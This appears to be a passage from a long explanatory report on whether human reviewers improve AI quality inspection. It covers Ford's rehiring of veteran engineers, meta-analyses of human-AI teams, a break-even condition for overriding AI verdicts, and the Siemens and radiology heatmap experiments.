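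A design reviewer who misses a badly placed connector lets the fault into every car of that model, whereas a line inspector who misses a loose hose lets through one faulty car. The case for paying an expert to look is therefore much stronger at the design stage, and evidence that expert review works there wouldn't show that a factory should have a person check every camera's results.

Rosenholtz suggests that Ford brought the engineers back temporarily to train their own replacements, but Ford has not said the jobs are temporary. Handing over the knowledge once would probably not be enough anyway, since each new generation of cars has faults that nobody has seen before.

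### Did Ford dismiss engineers to replace them with AI?

Many outlets reported that Ford replaced engineers with AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Backfires at Ford* describes a decision to sack hundreds of engineers in favour of AI, and Hindustan Times' *$55 billion company rehires engineers after AI fails* writes of layoffs "to make room for AI". Neither gives a source. Fox 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* refers to AI-related layoffs, but the executives it quotes mention none. An AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, the OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures* (2026), also states that Ford "replaced" experienced engineers with AI.

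Ford did cut many salaried jobs, but it gave other reasons. In 2019 it planned to eliminate about 7,000, a tenth of its white-collar workforce, to save about $600 million a year, as Naughton reported in *Ford to Cut 900 Jobs This Week, 7,000 by August* (2019). In 2020 it sought to cut another 1,400 US salaried jobs and offered incentives to employees eligible to retire. Fox Business' *Ford looking to cut 1,400 US salaried jobs with retirement offers* quotes Galhotra's letter to employees.

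In February 2023 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, complained that the company needed 25% more engineers to do the same work (Bove, 2023, *Ford’s CEO is the new face of a more ‘efficient’ corporate America*). That June, Ford began cutting several hundred engineers and other salaried staff. *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (Michigan Public, 2023) links the cuts to costs and the move to electric vehicles. CBT News reports that Ford's salaried jobs had fallen by roughly 5,300 since 2020 and also attributes this to restructuring for electric vehicles.

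This evidence doesn't show whether Ford dismissed engineers in order to replace them with AI. A company's stated reasons can be incomplete, and Stan notes that Poon was vague about why the experienced engineers had left. Most likely, they left because Ford was cutting costs and offered retirement to long-serving staff, who tend to have the most unwritten knowledge. Managers may have worried less about losing that knowledge because they expected the new tools to make up for it, but no executive has said so publicly. Three years before the call was June 2023, so Ford seems to have started hiring veterans at about the time it was cutting other engineers.

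### The cameras stayed

Ford also kept and expanded its AI inspection on the assembly line. Galhotra told investors in October 2025 that the company had installed 900 AI cameras. By June 2026, one of its systems had more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*).

MENA TECH describes two systems. MAIVS, which started in January 2024, takes still photographs with smartphones on 3D-printed stands and checks that each vehicle has the right parts. AiTriz followed in December 2024 and uses live video to find parts out of place by as little as a millimetre. An engineering manager at the Dearborn truck plant in Michigan said many electrical faults used to go unnoticed until final inspection, when repairing one often meant removing seats or floor mats.

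These cameras were probably not the AI that failed, though some reports treat them as such. Ford's hiring apparently began in mid-2023, before either system existed. Poon's remark about design requirements also suggests that the failed tools were ones that check designs.

When the camera system detects a problem, such as a badly seated hose, it alerts the operator, who corrects it before the vehicle moves on. The operator can therefore catch a false alarm, but gets no prompt when the cameras miss a fault. Ford has not published a detection rate or a false reject rate for either system.

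### First place for new cars

Ford's survey result improved a lot. JD Power (2026) asked 78,514 people who had bought or leased a new car about problems in the first 90 days, and added data on repair visits. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, fewer than Nissan with 156 and Buick with 162. Only Porsche and Genesis, both premium brands, had fewer.

Ford reports that this was 41 fewer problems than the year before, which puts its 2025 score at 193. The industry average fell from 192 to 175 over the same year. Ford therefore went from about average to clearly better than average, and roughly 17 of its 41 points match the industry-wide improvement.

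Besides defects, the survey counts features that work as designed but annoy their owners, and better cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement. JD Power also gives awards to factories based only on defects and malfunctions, and its top award for the Americas went to a Hyundai Motor Group plant in Mexico. Ford's own biggest gain was in infotainment, such as screens and phone connections, which it credits to better software. Weekly reviews of hardware designs probably didn't cause that gain. Ford says powertrain reliability also improved significantly, and the veterans could well have helped with that.

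Ford's warranty and recall costs also seem to be falling. Farley said in June that the drop was saving the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Rosenholtz attributes those savings to the rehired engineers, but Farley doesn't mention the engineers in the fuller quotation. After Ford's third-quarter results, Whiston (2026) judged in *Ford Earnings*, an analysis for the investment research firm Morningstar, that the company was controlling its warranty costs well.

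### Why recalls tell a different story

Ford issued more recalls in 2025 than any carmaker had before in one year. Fox Business' *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts* (2025) reported 152, compared with 53 for second-place Honda and the previous record of 77, which General Motors set in 2014. Later reports give 153, probably because Ford filed one more before the year ended.

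Ford has since issued fewer recalls, but the number of vehicles recalled has not fallen, according to a comparison of 2025 with the first nine months of 2026 in *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026).

| Period | Recalls | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 153 | 12,958,128 |
| 2026, to 24 September | 75 | 14,037,387 |

Almost a third of the vehicles Ford recalled in 2026 were part of one February recall, for a software fault that could disable the lights and brakes on a trailer. More recalls followed in the autumn. One on 24 November covers 704,152 vehicles that may let carbon monoxide into the cabin, according to Recall Atlas' *Ford Motor Company* (2026), a copy of the US regulator's data.

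Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator", and he is largely right, because a recall counts in the year the company files it, however old the cars are. The News Wheel's *7.4 Million Ford Vehicles Already Recalled in 2026* (2026) lists one from January that covers 116,672 vehicles from the 2013 to 2019 model years, whose engine heaters could catch fire. Most of the recalls in the first part of 2025 concerned vehicles from before 2023, according to MENA TECH, so no design review in 2025 could have prevented those faults.

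The recall count also rises when a company searches its old cars more carefully, even while its new cars get better. In late 2024 the regulator fined Ford for failing to comply with recall rules, and Ford agreed to change its procedures under a three-year order. In October 2025 Ford said it had more than doubled its team of safety and technical experts over the previous two years. In LaReau (2025), *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem*, the head of a consumer safety group says the numbers look like a "quality disaster" only to people who don't know about the regulator's pressure on Ford.

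Age can't explain every recall, however. The trailer fault affected some 2026 and 2027 models as well as older ones. In October Ford recalled 36,994 Lincoln Navigators from the 2025 to 2027 model years because the front passenger seat could move by itself. Daily Voice's *Crash, Injury Risks Prompt Several Ford Recalls Amid Growing Safety Concerns* (2026) explains that second-row passengers can adjust that seat from a touchscreen, and that residue on the screen could make the seat move. A design review is meant to catch this kind of failure, but the reports don't say when Ford settled the design or whether a veteran reviewed it.

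A fairer measure would compare cars at the same age, for example the shares of 2022 and 2026 models that Ford recalls within three years of sale. The 2026 figure won't exist until about 2029. Galhotra could not say when the recall numbers would start to improve.

### What the case can prove

The veterans were one change among many, and most of the others could have improved quality too. The last column of the table is a judgement about where the effects of each change would most likely appear.

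| What Ford changed | When | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one head | 2023 | Fewer faults that fall between teams |
| Replaced about two-thirds of senior leaders in those areas | Over several years | Could affect anything |
| Added 350 veteran engineers | About 2023 to 2026 | Fewer design flaws |
| Installed AI cameras | From January 2024 | Fewer missing or loose parts |
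| Sent staff into suppliers' plants and checked suppliers' designs earlier | Not stated | Fewer faulty bought-in parts |
| Set up a 40-person software quality team and automated tests | Not stated | Fewer software faults |

Ford credits its work with suppliers with a 30% fall in problems at the launch of new vehicles. Jacobs reports that Ford addressed software problems with more automation, adding more than 100,000 AI-driven tests that engineers can rerun after a late code change. Ford's improvement therefore involved more than replacing AI with people.

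Ford's original quality problems also have other possible explanations. In February 2023 Farley told investors that Ford hadn't known the wiring harness in its electric Mach-E was 1.6 kilometres longer than necessary. *The Ford we didn't know* (2023), an editorial from the engineering society SAE, treats this as a failure of management and product development. Jacobs mentions difficult launches of the Explorer and Aviator, supply problems during the pandemic and teams that worked in isolation. Any of these could have caused defects even in a company that used no AI.

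Even an unambiguous result would not show whether people and AI together do better than full automation, because Ford never described using full automation. Relying "more and more" on automated systems implies that engineers still made some of the decisions. Ford moved from one mix of people and automation to another with more expertise, and there was no comparison group, such as new models that the veterans didn't review.

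The executives' testimony is still decent evidence that the problem happened at Ford. Companies seldom volunteer that an AI project disappointed them, and Poon's explanation is plausible, since a tool can't apply knowledge that nobody gave it. But the testimony is weak evidence of how much the problem mattered, because the executives told the story while celebrating an award, when an old mistake makes the recovery look better.

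Ford could learn more from its weekly reviews by recording, for each possible failure a veteran finds, whether the automated tools had already passed the design and whether tests later confirmed the flaw. A few hundred such records would show how often the veterans catch real faults that the tools miss, and how often they object to designs that were fine. To measure the effect on finished cars, Ford could give the extra reviews to some new models first and compare them with the rest.

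## When does adding a human reviewer beat AI alone?

Adding a human reviewer to an AI improves the results only if the reviewer fixes more mistakes than they add. In experiments where the AI alone was more accurate than people alone, people working with the AI did worse, on average, than the AI alone. Some people still believe that the combination always does best, partly because "better" can mean better than people alone or better than the AI alone.

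### Better than whom?

Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that they do better than both people alone and AI alone. A manager considering adding reviewers to an automated line needs to know whether people with AI would do better than AI alone, and a finding of augmentation doesn't show that.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with two tasks from another group's research. The tasks used the same interface and participant pool, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

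| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

AI helped people in both tasks, but people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone only in the bird task. With the hotel reviews, AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but AI alone was still 4 points more accurate than people using it.

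Without the AI-only column, both rows would look like successes for teamwork, and many studies do not report that column. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers a compliance task in which reviewers check whether a request for a court ruling against an absent defendant meets the requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 points more accurate than those without it and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. That is a good reason to give the assistant to people who already do this work, but a comparison with unassisted reviewers can't show whether the AI alone would have done better.

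Even researchers who measure the AI alone can blur the two ideas. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists used an AI to mark brief arousals in sleep recordings. With its help, they often beat the AI alone on clinically important counts, but typically not at identifying individual arousals. The paper still concludes that the joint results are more reliable than the AI's, without limiting this claim to the counts.

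### What the pooled experiments found

Researchers often use Hedges' g to combine experiments that measure different things. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built AI agents that find, read and summarise experiments on people working with generative AI. By October 2026 their collection, the largest so far, held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

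The same researchers had found this pattern with older technology in a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Few of those experiments used generative AI, and the two analyses have almost no experiments in common.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

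In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 study, the benefit of combining people with AI depended most on which did better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That judgement mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

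Compared with the AI alone, whether or not the AI outperformed the human, people working with AI had an average g of 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. This average is of little use to a factory because it combines experiments in which people greatly improved on a weak AI with experiments in which they made a strong AI's results worse. A factory first has to find out whether its own AI is weak or strong.

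Pass-or-fail work looks less promising than most. On tasks with a yes-or-no output, humans and AI working together had an average g of −0.53 compared with the better of the two working alone. On tasks that involved creating content, the average was 0.19, though that could be chance. Individual results varied widely. In the 2024 analysis, 44% of the effect sizes for decision tasks scored on accuracy were positive. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people who made stock decisions with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the people and the AI working separately.

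These results have two weaknesses, though neither turns the loss into a gain. The 2026 figure against the better of the two comes from 54 experiments, and leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks it to −0.20. The baseline is also slightly high because it uses whichever of the two did better in each experiment, while a company has to choose before it sees the results.

### The break-even condition

Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. A reviewer looks at every output, corrects a share *c* of the errors and wrongly overrules a share *o* of the correct outputs. The review fixes (1 − *a*)*c* of all outputs and spoils *ao* of them, so accuracy afterwards is

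*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *ao*.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ao*, or

*c* / *o* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

This is the earlier rule that more than half of all overrides must be right, but writing it with *c* and *o* shows how the standard for the reviewer rises with the AI's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the reviewer must be more than 9 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a correct one, and at 99%, more than 99 times as likely.

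Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrules 3% of correct outputs, a ratio of about 13.

| AI accuracy | Ratio needed | Errors fixed per 1,000 | Errors added per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 40 | 27 | 91.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 4 | 30 | 96.4% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but the better AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to overrule by mistake. When the AI is 99% accurate, even a reviewer who corrected every error would lower overall accuracy by overruling more than about 1% of the correct outputs. A reviewer who improved accuracy when a factory installed its system can therefore reduce it after a few upgrades.

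Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a closely related result. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always matches their verdict when they agree. Synergy then occurs exactly when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision follows the person instead of the AI.

They also give counts from seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then made a final decision. The rates below follow from those counts.

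| Study | AI accuracy | *c* | *o* | *c*/*o* | Ratio needed | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 83% | 49% | 16.3% | 3.0 | 5.0 | −5.6 points |
| Heart traces | 70% | 29% | 17.3% | 1.6 | 2.3 | −3.6 points |
| Knee scans | 80% | 66% | 20.0% | 3.3 | 4.1 | −3.0 points |
| Inflamed lesions, endoscopy | 81% | 39% | 9.9% | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.5 points |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 80% | 63% | 10.4% | 6.0 | 4.0 | +4.3 points |
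| Bowel lesions, endoscopy | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | +7.3 points |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 11.2% | 7.7 | 3.5 | +10.4 points |

Clinicians improved on the AI in three of the seven studies, and in those three they had been slightly more accurate than the AI before they saw its output. In the other four, the AI had been more accurate than the unaided clinicians. This matches the 2024 meta-analysis, although five of the seven studies used a simulated AI.

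Judging by the counts, the failures came at least as much from reviewers overruling the AI when it was right as from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Clinicians reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors, a higher share than clinicians did in the colitis study, where review helped. They lost accuracy because they also overruled a fifth of its correct outputs, usually by sticking to a wrong first diagnosis. Urging them to be more sceptical of the AI could have made the results worse.

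### Mistakes that people and AI share

A faint scratch or an ambiguous sentence is hard for both the AI and the reviewer. The reviewer is therefore less accurate on the items the AI gets wrong than on other items, which makes *c* lower than it would be if the two made mistakes independently.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared panels of three people with Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or a plan was unsafe. They counted the most common answer in each panel as its answer. The panels were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong, the panels were right only 36.7% of the time. Of all the questions, the panels were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7%, and wrong where it was right on 15.5%.

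Other panels saw three candidate answers from Sonnet before choosing. They did 7.3 points better on the questions Sonnet got right, but their accuracy on the questions it got wrong was only 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a company that tracked only that number would not notice that its reviewers had become much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design this comparison to establish cause and effect, but over-reliance on advice is a likely explanation.

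A second AI would probably have been a less useful checker than a person. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini. People therefore bring a different view, but it differs from a model's much less than their overall accuracy suggests.

There is even less room for improvement when the AI is much more accurate than people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a model that was about 19 points more accurate. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Using each side's confidence to choose between their answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

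Shared errors can even put augmentation in doubt. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who makes a numerical prediction without knowing exactly how good the AI's prediction is. In their model, the person can be sure of gaining from the AI only if

γ < δV.

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth, and V is the share of the variation in the person's own prediction that is error. If the errors are unrelated or tend to cancel out, any AI known to be informative meets the condition. The more the errors coincide, the better the AI or the worse the person must be to meet it. Byun and Wilder found that people's and language models' errors tended to coincide in real forecasting data. Asking the models to consider what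 others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

This is a reason for factories to give reviewers something other than the picture the AI used. A reviewer looking at the same dim photograph is likely to miss the same scratch as the AI, but one who can tilt the part under a lamp has a better chance of seeing it.

### When an escape costs more than a false reject

The break-even condition treats all errors as equally bad. If an escape costs E and a false reject costs R, review pays when

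E × (escapes fixed − escapes added) + R × (false rejects fixed − false rejects added)

is greater than the cost of the reviewer's time. A review can therefore lower accuracy and still be worthwhile, or raise accuracy and do harm.

This example uses the batch of 10,000 units from the first section, in which the AI misses 5 of 100 defective units and wrongly rejects 495 good ones. The hypothetical reviewer performs like See's weapons inspectors, who caught 85% of defects and rejected 35% of good parts, and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. The last column excludes the reviewer's wages.

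| What the reviewer checks | Escapes | False rejects | Accuracy | Review pays if one escape costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 495 | 95% | – |
| Units the AI passed | 1 | 3,787 | 62% | more than about 775 false rejects |
| Units the AI rejected | 19 | 173 | 98% | less than about 23 false rejects |

Having a reviewer check the passed units greatly reduces accuracy, but it could make sense for a part whose failure would bring down an aircraft. If the reviewer checks the rejected units instead, accuracy is excellent, but nearly four times as many defective parts reach customers.

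The factory could also move the AI's threshold. In the first section's example, the strict setting gives 1 escape and 1,485 false rejects, which is far better than having a person check the passed units. The lenient setting gives 20 escapes and 99 false rejects, which is similar to having a person check the rejected units and needs no extra labour. The rates behind these settings are invented, and See's inspectors rejected an unusual number of good parts, so a real comparison might favour the reviewer. The factory should still compare them, because a reviewer who beats the AI at its current threshold may not beat it at a better one.

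### Did the experiments divide the work badly?

Most of these experiments tested a single, arguably poor design, in which a person decides every case after seeing the AI's advice. Dividing the work between people and AI might do better. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned different parts of the task to each in advance. In one, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people edited summaries written by an AI, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote themselves.

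By 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues had more experiments of this kind and found better results where people and AI divided the work (p = 0.031). They treat this as a finding to investigate further, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with divided work may differ in other ways.

Whether adding a human reviewer helps depends on knowing which cases to give to the person and which to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) checked facts more accurately when they used the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's than when they relied on either alone. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between a person's answer and a model's, and even with the best-performing rule for each set-up, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

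*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a mathematical reason for the difficulty. It considers rules that combine calibrated scores from several sources into a yes-or-no decision. If such a rule is never less accurate than its *worst* source in any situation, it must in effect always follow the same source, except when another is completely certain. To do better, a company needs evidence about where each source makes mistakes.

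Another option is to keep the judgements independent. In a procedure tested by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If everyone's errors are independent and each person is right with probability *h*, this procedure overrules a wrong AI verdict only when both people are right, so *c* = *h*². It overrules a correct one only when both people are wrong, so *o* = (1 − *h*)². The procedure then beats the AI alone if

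(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*).

Two people who are each more than 75% accurate could improve on a 90% accurate AI in this way. They would each need to be about 91% accurate to improve on a 99% accurate AI.

Real errors are not independent, so the results are more modest. Across ten data sets, including cancer diagnosis and detecting misinformation, the procedure was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, while the independent tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right. However, when the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its verdict in only 47% of disagreements. Those rates imply that the procedure fixed about 6 of the AI's errors per 100 cases and added about 6, so it was about as accurate as the AI alone. Giving people the AI's advice fixed about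 10 errors and added about 14. The procedure also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set.

This objection therefore supports only the narrower claim that a well-designed division of labour can beat full automation. It doesn't show that the usual arrangement, in which a reviewer sees the AI's verdict and then confirms or changes it, can do so.

### Did the experiments leave out what reviewers know?

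Laboratory tasks often give the person and the AI the same photograph or paragraph, so they do not test the judgement about context that a reviewer could bring at work.

Some field evidence supports this objection. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes earlier research in which child-welfare call workers used other information to avoid some of the errors they would have made by relying on an AI's risk assessment alone. But the workers were often unsure which facts the model already had.

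That uncertainty matters because people can count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even though the two overlap. For example, an inspector who sees a stain and then gets an AI warning about the same stain may feel doubly sure the part is bad.

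In this model, the best arrangement depends on the overlap. With little overlap, the person and the AI do best together until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so the pairing helps only once the AI is fairly good. With a lot of overlap, the pairing is never best, and the person does best alone until the AI is good enough to take over. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

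Reviewers may also fail to make good use of what they know. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that information the AI lacks makes synergy possible, but its participants failed to use some valuable signals that the AI used effectively. Similarly, the emergency doctors described earlier were no more accurate than a simple rule, despite their extra knowledge.

Outside knowledge raises *c* for errors that depend on a missing fact, but it doesn't lower *o*. The objection is therefore convincing for a particular factory if its reviewers know such facts and mostly leave the AI's other verdicts alone. Neither laboratory averages nor a general appeal to human context is enough to tell whether they do.

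### What if accuracy is not the only aim?

A company may want a person involved so that someone can answer for a decision or explain it to a customer. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that it is too narrow to ask only whether a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. They would also consider fairness, accountability, legal compliance and how well the process works when conditions change. For example, a platform's moderators and its AI could be very accurate overall but remove far more legitimate posts in one language than in another.

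Vaccaro and colleagues argue that including people may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, provided it reduces the number of rare errors with extreme consequences. Whether it does so needs testing, because a reviewer who sees one serious defect a year may not recognise it.

Looking beyond accuracy can also count against human review. Ferrario and colleagues note that the usual definition of synergy ignores both the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. In the 90% example above, 1,000 reviews removed a net 13 errors, or one for every 77 items. At a minute per item, that is about an hour and a quarter of work for each error removed. That much work would be worthwhile for medicines but not for paper cups.

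These are legitimate reasons to employ reviewers, but they are separate from the claim that people and AI together make fewer errors. A company that keeps reviewers for accountability should still measure *c* and *o*, since customers bear the consequences if the person answerable for the decisions is making them worse.

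## What did experiments on factory inspection find?

In an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory, experienced workers who saw only an AI's score for each product did worse than the AI alone. Workers who also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI detected a possible defect, did slightly better than the AI alone. They rejected fewer good products than the AI did but let through no fewer defective ones. How a factory presents the AI's output can therefore determine whether review helps.

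### The Siemens experiment

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021 and report it in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They recruited all 56 people available on one shift and excluded eight who ran out of time or performed implausibly badly. The remaining 48 had an average of 13.8 years' experience and knew the products well.

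Each worker judged the same 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, with missing, wrong or faulty components. Workers saw each board beside a reference image of a good one and clicked to approve or reject it. They had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per board.

The AI had learned from 200 other images, all of good boards. It gave each new image a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how closely the image resembled them. Workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but they didn't know how often it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned 22 workers to see the score alone and 26 to see the same score with a heatmap, which coloured the areas that differed most from a good board.

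| | AI alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Detection rate | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Escapes among 28 defective boards | 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| False rejects among 172 good boards | 3 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

The last two rows give averages per worker, which follow from the published rates.

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers in both groups typically took about five seconds per board, so the heatmap did not slow inspection. It also made results more consistent between workers, which matters to a factory that can't choose who is on shift. Including the excluded workers in the analysis raises the gap to 8.1 points, so the exclusions did not create the effect.

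### Why the score alone made things worse

Workers with the score alone corrected 86.4% of the AI's errors (the rate *c* from the previous section) and wrongly overruled 6.5% of its correct outputs (*o*). With the heatmap, they corrected 96.9% of errors and wrongly overruled 1.4% of correct outputs.

According to the supplement to Senoner and colleagues' paper, the AI was right on 195 of the 200 boards, a plain accuracy of 97.5%, so it made only five errors. The average worker with the score alone corrected 86% of those errors, or about four, but also changed about 13 correct verdicts to wrong ones. The average worker with the heatmap corrected nearly all five errors and changed about three correct verdicts to wrong ones.

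Rearranging the break-even condition shows that review raises accuracy only when the AI's own accuracy is below *c* / (*c* + *o*). That limit is about 93% for workers with the score and 98.6% for workers with the heatmap. The AI's accuracy was 97.5%, so workers with the score made its results worse and workers with the heatmap improved them.

These limits are only illustrative, because *c* and *o* would change if Siemens installed a different AI. A better AI would probably make subtler mistakes, which would lower *c*. The estimates of *c* also come from workers looking at the same five images, which may have been unusually easy for a person to get right.

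The heatmap probably helped by sparing workers much of the search, the part of inspection that people do worst. A worker who sees only a score of 70 knows that something may be wrong but still has to find it among all the components on the board. If nothing turns up in a few seconds, approving the board seems reasonable. With a heatmap, the worker can compare the coloured spot with the same spot on the reference image. Workers with the score alone approved, on average, more than four of the 26 defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged, which fits this explanation.

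### How secure is the gain over the AI alone?

The heatmap group's average balanced accuracy was 0.7 points higher than the AI's, and 19 of its 26 workers beat the AI individually. This is evidence of synergy in factory work, but it is fragile. If the AI had caught one more of the 28 defective boards, its balanced accuracy would have been 97.3%, higher than the heatmap group's average. Senoner and colleagues designed the experiment to compare the two groups of workers, and none of their preregistered hypotheses compared workers with the AI alone.

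The gain also came entirely from rejecting fewer good boards. Workers with heatmaps caught nearly all of the defects that the AI missed, but they approved about as many defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged, so two defective boards still passed inspection. Senoner and colleagues consider a missed defect more serious than a false reject in this factory, so review reduced the less serious kind of error. At five seconds a board, checking all 200 takes about 17 minutes and saves a little over two good boards, so whether review is worthwhile depends on what a board costs.

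In the experiment, 14% of the images showed defective boards, a higher share than these workers usually see, and the task lasted about half an hour. On a normal shift, after hours of looking at mostly good boards, workers may correct fewer than 97% of the AI's errors.

The factory experiment also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the AI helped the workers. Senoner and colleagues included such a group when they repeated the task online with 430 people who had no special knowledge of circuit boards. Balanced accuracy rose from 72.4% without AI to 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. Even the heatmap group was 8 points below the AI alone, so these participants would have done better to leave the AI's verdicts unchanged.

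Experience mattered about as much as the heatmap did. Siemens workers with only the score (88.6%) did about as well as online participants with the heatmap (87.6%), although the two experiments also differed in pay and setting. The only group to beat the AI was the Siemens workers with the heatmap.

### The same test with radiologists

A medical experiment helps show whether heatmaps work as well when images are harder to interpret. Senoner and colleagues asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. Again, some saw only a score and others also saw a heatmap.

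| | AI alone | Radiologists with score | Radiologists with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Detection rate | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct outputs followed | – | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | – | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmap raised doctors' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points, but it made them slightly less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The whole benefit came from following correct outputs more often, mostly when the AI judged a lung to be healthy.

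Whether radiologists with heatmaps improved on the AI also depends on the measure. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, or 90%. The rates in the table imply a plain accuracy of only about 79% for radiologists with heatmaps, so by that measure they made the AI's results much worse. Yet their balanced accuracy was higher than the AI's, because they found on average 6.3 of the seven X-rays with lesions, while the AI found five. They also raised about seven more false alarms than the AI. That is about five extra false alarms for each additional lesion found, compared with about eight for radiologists who saw only the score. If a missed lesion is worse than five unnecessary follow-up scans, which seems likely, a hospital should prefer the radiologists with heatmaps to the AI at this setting. It should also check whether the AI with a stricter threshold would find as many lesions with fewer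 false alarms.

Heatmaps may have helped less with errors on the X-rays because a doctor can't verify them as easily. Every good circuit board of one type looks the same, so a worker can check a coloured spot against the reference image, but healthy chests differ from one another. Also, the circuit board heatmap marked physical differences from a good product, while the X-ray heatmap marked the areas that most influenced the AI's prediction.

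### Boxes on chocolate bars

Real heatmaps sometimes highlight the wrong place, but the Siemens results don't separate those cases. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two laboratory experiments on such cases at Dresden University of Technology. Each had 30 participants, most of them in their twenties.

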